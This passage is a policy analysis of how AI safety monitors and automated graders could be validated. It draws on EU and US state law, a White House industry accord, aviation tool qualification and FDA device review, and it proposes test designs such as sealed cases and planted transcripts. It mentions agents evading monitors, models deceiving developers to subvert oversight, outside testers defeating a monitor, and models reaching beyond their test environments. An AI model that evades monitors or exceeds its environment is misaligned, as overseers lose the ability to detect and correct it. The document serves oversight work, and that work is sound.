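Companies will look to technical standards to learn what level of accuracy counts as "appropriate". If a company follows a standard that the EU has officially listed, authorities presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. In December 2025, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, described the standard for human oversight as still under development.

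A finished standard may not contain a pass mark either. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that a standard for all AI systems cannot set meaningful performance thresholds, because a miss rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to define test methods and a separate profile for each sector to set the thresholds. A clinical profile, for example, could require a minimum sensitivity and specificity at a stated disease prevalence.

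This division of work is sensible and resembles FDA's practice of writing separate rules for each type of CAD software. But AI monitoring has no established sector, with its own regulator and professional bodies, to write the profile. Until someone writes one, each company will choose its own threshold.

Some of the general methods that Bisconti and Galisai propose would suit monitors well. An LLM can give different verdicts on the same transcript, so a test that runs each case once may not be repeatable. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that laboratories measure how much results vary between runs and between hardware configurations, and report safety metrics with confidence intervals. Under their proposal, providers would also decide in advance which changes to a system require a new evaluation, much as a device manufacturer does in a change control plan.

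### The code of practice for the largest models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and additional ones for those that pose "systemic risk". Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter covers monitors more directly than the high-risk rules do, because it lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs among the possible safety measures.

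Developers who sign the chapter agree to assess whether their safety measures work as planned and how easily someone could get around them. The more a model's safety depends on a measure, the more thorough the assessment should be. Under the chapter, model evaluations should also measure what they are supposed to measure and produce results that are reproducible and carry over to real conditions. These requirements should cover an automated grader whenever its scores are part of the evaluation.

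A developer could meet these commitments with the kind of evidence FDA expects, such as miss rates with confidence intervals on unseen cases. It could also meet them with much weaker evidence, because the chapter does not prescribe a measure, a sample size or an experiment with human reviewers. The strength of the evidence will depend largely on how hard the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, questions what developers send it. The public will see at most summaries of the reports that developers send to the AI Office.

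### Published error rates for content moderation

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that moderate content automatically to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their software, along with its purpose and any safeguards. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language and pay for an independent audit every year.

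The law covers software that checks users' posts rather than AI agents, but the task is similar. A moderation program also reads huge numbers of mostly harmless items and decides which to flag or remove. The breakdown by language serves the same purpose as the FDA's subgroup results, since a program that works well in English could miss most harmful posts in Maltese without lowering the average much.

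The law doesn't define the error rate precisely, so a platform might report the share of automated removals that it later reversed. That share is easy to count but can be far below the share that were wrong. Suppose the software removes a million posts, 50,000 of them by mistake. If users appeal a tenth of the mistakes and the platform reverses 80% of the appealed removals, it restores 4,000 posts. The reversal rate is 0.4%, although 5% of the removals were wrong.

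Even the 5% would not be the false alarm rate, and neither figure reveals how many harmful posts the software left online.

A law that required AI companies to publish "the error rate" of their monitors would allow the same problem. A company could report how often its staff overturned a flag, which leaves out the transcripts no one read.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer assesses whether its safety measures work, including how it uses third parties. It must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight.

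SB 53 mentions monitoring directly in its definition of a critical safety incident. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring", if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The developer must report such an incident to the state within 15 days. Like medical error reports, these reports cover only what someone notices, and the law does not require the developer to measure how often a model could subvert a monitor.

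SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer could therefore be penalized for publishing a materially misleading miss rate. This may also discourage a cautious company from publishing any miss rate, since the law does not require one.

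New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described an Illinois law, SB 315, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors will learn much more about a monitor by planting misconduct and counting how much the monitor catches than by confirming that the company runs the monitor described in its framework.

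Another California law, SB 243, covers a narrower kind of detection. Operators of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" and, from July 2027, report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

The number of referrals alone cannot show whether the detection works. Suppose two operators each have 2,000 users at risk and each make 1,500 referrals, each for a different user. The first might refer 1,400 at-risk users and 100 others, while the second refers 300 at-risk users and 1,200 others. Their sensitivities would be 70% and 15%, but both would report the same number of referrals to the state.

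### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
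- an internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working, and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- a committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The Accord therefore covers monitors. Its first point also commits the companies to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

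The second layer comes close to requiring validation of monitors, but the Accord does not specify which kind of check "operating as intended" calls for. An internal team could confirm that a monitor is switched on, reads the right transcripts and sends its flags to the right people, or the team could measure what the monitor misses. Anthropic's coding monitor was operating as intended in the first sense when it missed 17% of real dangerous commands.

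The companies have since agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| By | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls, and try to have an independent board committee meet to check compliance |

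The January standards are the companies' first real opportunity to commit to a maximum miss rate or a minimum test size. Each company will have its own internal standards, however, and nothing requires them to be demanding. A device manufacturer also proposes its own criteria for success, but the FDA can reject them.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Companies may hire auditors a month before the standards exist. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the board committees could first meet before the auditors have found anything.

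The commitments are voluntary. President Trump called them "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The Accord leaves open the possibility of making them law later. The standards companies write in January could then become the starting point, so companies have good reason to include measured accuracy now.

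### Outside evaluators with inside access

Two of the signatories had already given outsiders access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, the independent evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

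Access of this kind could include testing the companies' monitors. The METR staff member who attacked Anthropic's monitors had already found a weakness that a synthetic test set did not reveal. Whether anyone runs a similar test at OpenAI depends on the scope each evaluator agreed to.

These evaluators can examine a monitor far more closely than FDA examines CAD software, since FDA mostly reviews tests that the manufacturer ran. But FDA can keep a weak product off the market, while METR can only describe what it finds and rely on the company, its customers or the public to react.

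### Voluntary guidance on measurement

Many companies voluntarily use the AI Risk Management Framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of its intended outcomes is that organisations check their own measurements. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) reproduce this outcome, MEASURE 4, in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*: "Feedback about efficacy of measurement is gathered and assessed." Another is that organisations document any risks they cannot measure.

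For an automated grader, MEASURE 4 would mean checking whether its scores reflect what the developer thinks they do. A company could do this properly by comparing the grader's scores with experts' judgments on a sample of answers from each model, but asking a few engineers whether the scores seem reasonable would also count as feedback. NIST's January 2026 draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models are closer to the subject but equally voluntary.

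Drug development has much stricter rules about software, but they have a similar gap. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, compared the main rules and standards that apply to AI agents in clinical trials, including the EU AI Act and guidance from FDA. The rules were broadly consistent on risk assessment, data integrity, monitoring and control of changes. They did not set minimum requirements for testing an agent's behaviour in realistic scenarios, for limiting its autonomy or for reconstructing the steps it took.

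Burugupalli and colleagues propose a framework to fill the gap, and it treats human review differently from how the AI Act does. A company first rates an agent's risk, and it cannot use human review to justify a low rating. It then tests that review as one of the controls. The rating also depends on what the agent could reach if its controls failed, not just on what it is allowed to do. Many of the authors work for companies that develop or sell such systems. The authors acknowledge that further work should test whether different assessors reach the same results.

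### How aviation qualifies a checking tool

Aviation has rules specifically for software that checks other software. Aircraft manufacturers use tools to write, analyse and test the programs that run on a plane. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires them to "qualify" any tool that replaces or reduces a required step if nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is reliable enough for that use. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to do this.

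The amount of proof DO-178C requires for a tool depends on how serious a failure of the aircraft software would be, from level A (catastrophic) to level D (minor), and on how the tool could do harm. It requires much more proof for a tool that generates code, which can put a fault into the aircraft, than for one that checks code, which can only miss a fault that is already there. The tool qualification levels run from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

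| What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce a fault into the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss a fault, when the manufacturer also relies on the tool to drop or reduce another safeguard | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss a fault, with the other safeguards still in place | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

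At TQL-5, the manufacturer writes down what the tool must do and tests that the tool does it in the setting where engineers will use it. At TQL-1, the manufacturer also needs detailed evidence of how the tool's developer designed, built and tested it, with rigour similar to that for the most critical aircraft software. The aviation authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

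The same distinctions are useful for AI. A grader that supplies a training signal belongs in the first row, because the model can learn the grader's mistakes and repeat them after deployment. A monitor belongs in the second row if a company relies on it instead of asking people for approval, as Anthropic does with auto mode. A monitor that adds flags to transcripts that people would read in full anyway belongs in the third. The same program could fall into all three rows if a company used it in different ways, and each use would need different evidence.

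Copying the aviation rules exactly would create two problems. The rules can require less proof from a checking tool because the manufacturer has already developed the aircraft software under strict controls, so few faults should remain for the tool to miss. AI developers cannot give the same assurance about an agent, and a monitor may be the main safeguard against its misconduct. The tests in the aviation rules also suit tools with exact requirements, such as recording which lines of code have been run during testing. Deception has no such exact definition, so a developer would have to estimate how often a monitor misses it from a sample of cases.

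The exemption for tools whose output someone verifies would be even riskier to apply to AI monitors. An engineer can verify generated code against a written specification, using methods that the standard prescribes. A person who reviews an AI monitor's verdict often has only the transcript and their own judgment. In Yan's experiment, people approved almost half of the overstepping actions that a model referred to them.

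## What a validation requirement for AI monitors could contain

Proposals to review AI before release, as the FDA reviews drugs, are almost a decade old. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) argued that lawsuits and criminal law could not adequately address the harm complex algorithms might do, and that a federal agency should have to approve certain new ones before companies sell them. *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called for something similar in October 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety tests before companies use certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

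These proposals cover AI products in general. A rule for monitors could be much narrower, because a monitor has one job and testers can count how often it fails.

### Reviewing a model or reviewing a use

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, concludes that general-purpose models are at least as complex and novel as the FDA's class III devices, the highest-risk group. It recommends one approval gate for the model itself and another for high-risk applications. At the model gate, the developer would have to prove safety and third parties would audit the evidence.

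The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is more sceptical and calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It argues that the approach works best for a particular application, since nobody can list in advance every harm a general-purpose model might do. By this argument, a monitor is a good candidate for review, even if it runs on a general-purpose model.

The AI Now Institute also finds that the FDA has the most power before a product goes on sale, because the manufacturer cannot earn anything from it until the FDA allows the sale. A company that builds a monitor for its own agents doesn't sell the monitor, so a requirement would need a different trigger, such as when the company drops another safeguard, like human approval, because it relies on the monitor instead.

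Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI* (2024) defines approval regulation as minimum experiments combined with a government licence that depends on them. A law could require the experiments and their publication without giving anyone the power to refuse a licence, which would answer some objections to FDA-style review. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* warns that licensing would lead to technological stagnation. *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, suggests that a process like 510(k) clearance could suit AI of limited risk but might slow or discourage development.

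### What not to copy from device law

Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that device law fits medical AI badly. FDA cleared 1,195 of 1,247 AI devices (96%) through the 510(k) route, often because they were equivalent to older products that contained no AI. Similar design is a fair sign of similar behaviour in catheters, but not in trained models. Kim cites an experiment in which researchers retrained the same language model several times, changing only the random starting values of its last layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. Kim also cites a review of 86 radiology systems, in which 70 did worse on external data, a few of them by more than 20%.

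Kim describes the 510(k) route as having no testing requirements. That is too strong for detection software, whose special controls require performance tests. The criticism is stronger for the five largest categories of AI device, which account for nearly half of all AI devices and have no special controls relevant to AI.

Kim considers three reforms. The FDA could keep the present system but accept a new AI device as equivalent to an older one only if it performs as well on recent cases that were not in its training data. It could regulate medical AI like drugs, since the effects of both have to be found by experiment. Or it could create a new centre for medical AI, which Kim thinks is the best long-term option. Whichever reform is right for medicine, a rule for AI monitors should compare versions by their results on the same unseen cases. A shared design or underlying model is very weak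 evidence that two versions miss the same things.

### The parts of the requirement

The requirement below combines existing practice from several fields with some new elements. None of the organisations named here has proposed it as a whole.

| Part | Borrowed from | New element |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intended use | FDA's device rules | Names the agent that the monitor watches |
| Demands that depend on the monitor's role | Aviation's rules for checking tools | Covers monitors that replace human approval |
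| Standalone test on sealed cases | FDA's guidance | A separate test against deliberate evasion |
| Reader study, or a test of the whole system | FDA's guidance; Chatrath and colleagues | Compares reviewers with the monitor's own score |
| Label with known failure conditions | FDA's device rules | States how well reviewers must perform |
| Change plan | FDA's change control plans | A new agent triggers a new test |
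| Checks in use | Airport security | Tests the monitor and its reviewers together |
| Independent tester | Ada Lovelace Institute's proposals | Holds the sealed cases |

The statement of intended use should also specify what happens if the evidence falls short. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes this for AI that judges people, such as job applicants. An institution would write a "Validity Case" that links each claim to its evidence and to the uses that evidence permits. If the evidence fails, the institution would narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions it had already made. For a monitor that turns out to miss most data theft, this would mean removing data theft from its stated use, adding another safeguard and searching old transcripts again.

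The monitor's role determines which tests matter most. If people read every transcript anyway, the main question is whether the flags help or distract them. If the monitor chooses which transcripts people read, its misses matter more, because nobody will read the transcripts it fails to flag. If it blocks actions by itself, there are no readers to study, so the company should test the whole system with a real agent trying to complete tasks.

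A monitor that blocks commands needs a test of the whole system, not only of single commands, because a blocked agent can try again. Auto mode, Anthropic's coding monitor, missed 17% of real dangerous commands, and it asks the user to step in after three blocks in a row. If an agent made three attempts at the same dangerous act, and misses were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Misses on similar commands are probably not independent, and a blocked agent often chooses something safer, so only a whole-system test can give the real figure. The test should also count the legitimate tasks the monitor prevents.

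### A worked example

Suppose a company's coding agent completes a million tasks a month. A monitor reads every transcript, flags some, marks the suspicious steps and gives a score. Twenty security reviewers read the flagged transcripts the next day and escalate or dismiss each one. About 1 transcript in 10,000 contains an unauthorised action, or about 100 a month. The numbers are illustrative.

The company wants reviewers to escalate at least 70% of the bad transcripts. It also wants a false alarm rate below 0.1%, or at most about 1,000 false alarms a month. If the monitor catches 90 of the 100 bad transcripts, reviewers would read up to 1,090 flagged transcripts, of which about 8% would be bad. At ten minutes per transcript, the review would take up to roughly 180 hours a month.

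| Test | Cases and people | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 300 bad transcripts, 60 for each of five types of misconduct | At most 34 missed |
| False alarms | 20,000 consecutive ordinary transcripts | At most 12 false alarms |
| Reader study | 120 flagged transcripts, half of them bad; 20 reviewers, each reading all of them with and without the monitor's marks | Higher AUC with the marks than without, and higher than the monitor's score alone; at least 82.4% of bad transcripts escalated |
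| Deliberate evasion | Two outside testers for three weeks | No pass mark; the label gives the result |

The limit of 34 misses follows the same reasoning as the sample-size rule for a test with no misses. A monitor with a true miss rate of 15% would pass only about 4% of the time, so passing is good evidence that the rate is below 15%. A monitor with a true miss rate of 10% would pass about 81% of the time. Each bad transcript has to be a separate scenario, or the test has fewer independent cases than its total suggests. Even then, the test gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate for each type. If the monitor misses 6 of the 60 cases of one type, its true miss rate for that type could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

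The false alarm test uses 20,000 transcripts, but reviewers have to read only the ones that the monitor flags. About two of the 20,000 would be bad, and counting those as harmless hardly changes the false alarm rate. A monitor with an actual false alarm rate of 0.05% would pass about 79% of the time.

The reader study uses a cross-over design, with at least four weeks between the two sessions. To collect 60 false alarms at a rate of 0.05%, the company would have to run the monitor on about 120,000 additional ordinary transcripts. The reading takes 800 hours in total. FDA advises manufacturers to train readers on cases outside the test and invites them to submit the protocol for comment before the study starts, and both steps would be sensible here.

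Twenty reviewers should be enough to detect a useful gain. Suppose reviewers escalate 80% of the bad transcripts without the marks, and the gain from the marks has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between reviewers and 15 points between transcripts. In a fully crossed study, the margin of error would then be about ±5 points, and a true gain of 8 points would be statistically significant about 85% of the time. A real company would need to replace these guesses with data from a pilot study.

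The study should also include flagged transcripts in which the monitor marked the wrong step. These correspond to the unmarked cancers in Taplin's experiment, on which radiologists did worse with the software than without it. If 20 of the 60 bad transcripts are of this kind, the margin for them is about ±8.5 points, so the study could fail to detect a fall as large as the 7 points Taplin found. Choosing cases by the monitor's mistakes goes against FDA's advice, so the tester would have to weight these cases by how often they occur in practice when calculating the main result.

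The 82.4% figure comes from the target of 70% for the whole system. If the monitor catches at least 85% of bad transcripts, reviewers must escalate at least 0.70 / 0.85 of the bad transcripts they see. Chatrath and colleagues calculate a similar break-even value, the weakest human review that still lets a system meet its target, and require the lower end of a confidence interval to reach the target. Under that stricter rule, reviewers would need to escalate perhaps 87% of the bad transcripts in the study to show that their true rate is above 82.4%. If the company had 95% confidence in the monitor's rate and 95% confidence in the reviewers' rate, it could be at least 90% confident that the whole system meets the 70% target.

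Failing validation does not necessarily show that a monitor is bad. Chatrath and colleagues allow a result of "insufficient evidence", but they do not let the company adjust the monitor and retest it on the same cases.

### The label and the change plan

A label for this monitor might read as follows:

- Use: flags unauthorised actions by one named version of the coding agent, for trained security reviewers. It does not block anything.
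- Results: catches at least 85% of the tested types of misconduct, with fewer than 1 false alarm per 1,000 harmless transcripts.
- Condition: reviewers escalate at least 82.4% of the bad transcripts they see.
- Known failures: misses rise on very long transcripts and when the agent describes its surroundings as simulated.
- Evasion: the outside testers found a method that worked in 7 of 10 attempts.
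- Warning: the absence of a flag does not show that a transcript is safe.

The last line guards against off-label use. Engineers could start treating an unflagged transcript as an approved one, much as Kim fears doctors will come to rely on stroke alerts for diagnosis.

The change plan would require another standalone test for every new version of the monitor or the agent. It would also require new evidence of how well reviewers perform with the monitor whenever the display or the group of reviewers changes.

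Frequent tests use up sealed cases, because developers learn something from every result. If the tester holds 1,200 bad transcripts, draws 300 at random for each test and uses no case more than three times, the collection lasts at most 12 tests, or one year of monthly updates. The tester must therefore keep adding cases, which is probably the largest continuing cost.

### Why random audits find little

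When misconduct is this rare, reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts is a poor check on a monitor in use. With 10 missed transcripts among almost a million, a sample of 30,000 would contain about 0.3 of them on average.

| Share of bad transcripts the monitor catches | Bad ones expected among 30,000 unflagged | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 22% |
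| 0% | 3.0 | 5% |

A team that read all 30,000 transcripts and found no bad ones could be fairly sure that the monitor catches something, but could not tell whether it was good or mediocre. At ten minutes per transcript, the reading would take 5,000 hours. The table's figures also depend on reviewers recognising every bad transcript they read.

Reading the unflagged transcripts with the highest scores is more efficient. If half of the monitor's misses fell in the top 1% of unflagged scores, those 10,000 transcripts would contain five bad ones. However, this method finds only the misses that scored just below the threshold for flagging. Reviewers would not read a bad transcript that the monitor had scored as harmless, perhaps because the agent had persuaded the monitor that it was.

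### Planting test cases, as airports do

Airport security has the same difficulty, since luggage almost never contains a real bomb. Many airports therefore add stored X-ray images of weapons to the scans of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4%, and record whether the officer notices. The officer learns at once whether the threat was planted, then has to check the real bag again. Planting also makes threats less rare, which helps because people are more likely to miss things they seldom see.

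Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the planted images measure a useful skill.

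But the officers' success rate was higher on planted images than in the covert tests, where it was 79%. It also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the officers had improved or had learned to recognize the images. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, officers judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images may undermine the method. Planted transcripts could also look artificial, for example if the testers' instructions leave traces in the agent's wording. A company should therefore use planted transcripts mainly to notice a decline or to compare versions, and treat the success rate as probably too high.

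In the worked example, the tester could add 50 planted bad transcripts to the monitor's queue each month. If the monitor caught 45, its true sensitivity on such cases could be from 78% to 97%. If it caught 540 of 600 over a year, the range would narrow to about 88% to 92%. The 45 transcripts that reached reviewers each month would make up about 4% of their reading, at the upper end of the airports' range. The tester could also use them to see whether reviewers still escalate correct flags when most flags are false. Anthropic tried the same idea on a small scale with five staged transcripts.

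Each reviewer would see only about 27 planted transcripts a year, too few to judge reviewers individually. Buser and colleagues found that officers each had to see roughly 100 planted images before their scores distinguished good officers from weak ones with even modest reliability, and nearly twice as many once most officers were finding almost all of the images. At that rate, a reviewer would take almost four years to reach 100.

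Placing test transcripts directly in the monitor's queue also cannot reveal whether some real transcripts never reach the monitor. To check that, the company needs the equivalent of a covert test, in which it instructs an agent to misbehave harmlessly inside the real system. Buser and colleagues likewise argue that airports should keep their covert tests. With either kind of test, the tester must be ready to tell reviewers that the incident was planted. This must happen as soon as the reviewers have made their decision, before anyone shuts down a server or accuses a colleague.

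### Who does the testing

The company could run most of these tests itself, but someone else should hold the sealed cases and choose the planted ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that, across industries, third-party evaluations have consistently been higher quality than companies' evaluations of themselves. It wants compulsory industry fees to pay for regulators and outside evaluators so that they can stay independent.

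Fees can also have the opposite effect. AI Now Institute points out that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay its fees, which gives them leverage over it. Testers of AI monitors would have even less independence if each company chose and paid its own tester, because strict testers would lose customers. Companies could instead pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign the testers.

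The United States may settle on something between the two. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that industry and government could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by its member firms. This regulator could hold sealed cases for all its members. Like the FDA, it would need protection from the firms that fund it.

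### The extra step for graders

A grader needs a similar file, which must also include human marks for a sample of answers from every model it grades, because a grader can be much worse at judging one model than another.

Suppose people mark 200 good and 200 bad answers from each of two models. If the grader passes 95% of the good answers and fails 90% of the bad ones, its Youden's J is 0.85, with a margin of about ±0.05. The margin on the difference in J between the two models would be about ±0.07, so this sample could reveal a drop of 0.10 on the newer model, but probably not one of 0.05. The tester should set the largest acceptable difference before the test, and the company should not publish a ranking of the two models if the measured difference exceeds it.

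If a model fails 2% of the time, people would have to mark about 10,000 random answers to find 200 bad ones. Harder questions produce failures more often, but those failures may differ from the ones in ordinary use, so the file should report them separately.

### Objections to the medical comparison

Critics of the comparison with radiology can fairly say that AI monitoring has no equivalent of a biopsy. Mukundan and colleagues describe software that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs as a sound case for validation, because the disease is clearly defined and visible in the image. They also prove that if two explanations of hidden causes fit all the recorded observations equally well, no amount of similar data can show which is correct. By this reasoning, testers can validate a monitor that detects unauthorized file deletions or reports of tests that never ran, because records can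 show whether either happened, but they cannot validate a monitor for "deceptive intent" from transcripts alone. The comparison therefore holds only if companies limit a monitor's stated intended use to detecting the agent's actions rather than its intentions.

The most serious difference between a tumour and an AI agent is that the agent may try to evade the software that looks for it. A larger test set doesn't solve this problem, because a confidence interval describes cases like those in the test, and a new method of evasion is by definition unlike them. Outside testers can report how much effort it took to defeat the monitor, which is why the worked example includes them, but their failure to find a method would not prove that none exists. An agent under pressure from a monitor could also misbehave less often and hide it better, so the number of flags would fall and the company might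 take this as good news. Airports also face people who adapt, and they respond by changing their tests rather than relying on a single certificate.

AI models also change much faster than scanners. A reader study with four weeks between sessions could finish after the company has replaced the monitor being tested. For small changes, the company could rely on the old study if it shows that the new version does at least as well on sealed cases and marks similar steps, much as FDA allows for updated detection software. Kim's examples are a reason to limit such reuse, so the company should repeat the reader study at least once a year, or sooner if reviewers begin to escalate fewer of the planted cases.

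One reason to run the study is that reviewers may add nothing to the monitor's performance. In several of the experiments on AI-assisted checking, people with the AI's help did no better than the AI alone. If reviewers who see the monitor's marks rank transcripts no better than the monitor's own score does, the company should stop counting the reviewers as a safeguard and validate the monitor as one that acts alone. It might still want people to investigate incidents and answer for the decisions.

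The last objection is to certification itself. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns of "check-box certification" that distracts from enforcing existing law and lets companies capture the regulator. Ada Lovelace Institute expects the cost of compliance to favour large companies, and suggests lighter rules and practical support for small ones. For comparison, Hinton put the cost of approval for a new drug at around a billion dollars and said AI should face at least such a requirement, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

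The worked example is far cheaper than that because it needs only 800 hours of reading and a few hundred carefully made cases. A small developer might still struggle to pay for it, and a shared collection of sealed cases would help. The risk of false comfort is harder to remove. A monitor that passes the test in the example could still miss almost 15 of the 100 bad transcripts each month, and reviewers could dismiss some of those it catches. The certificate should therefore include the miss rate, the version of the agent and an expiry date, because the word "validated" alone would hide these failures.
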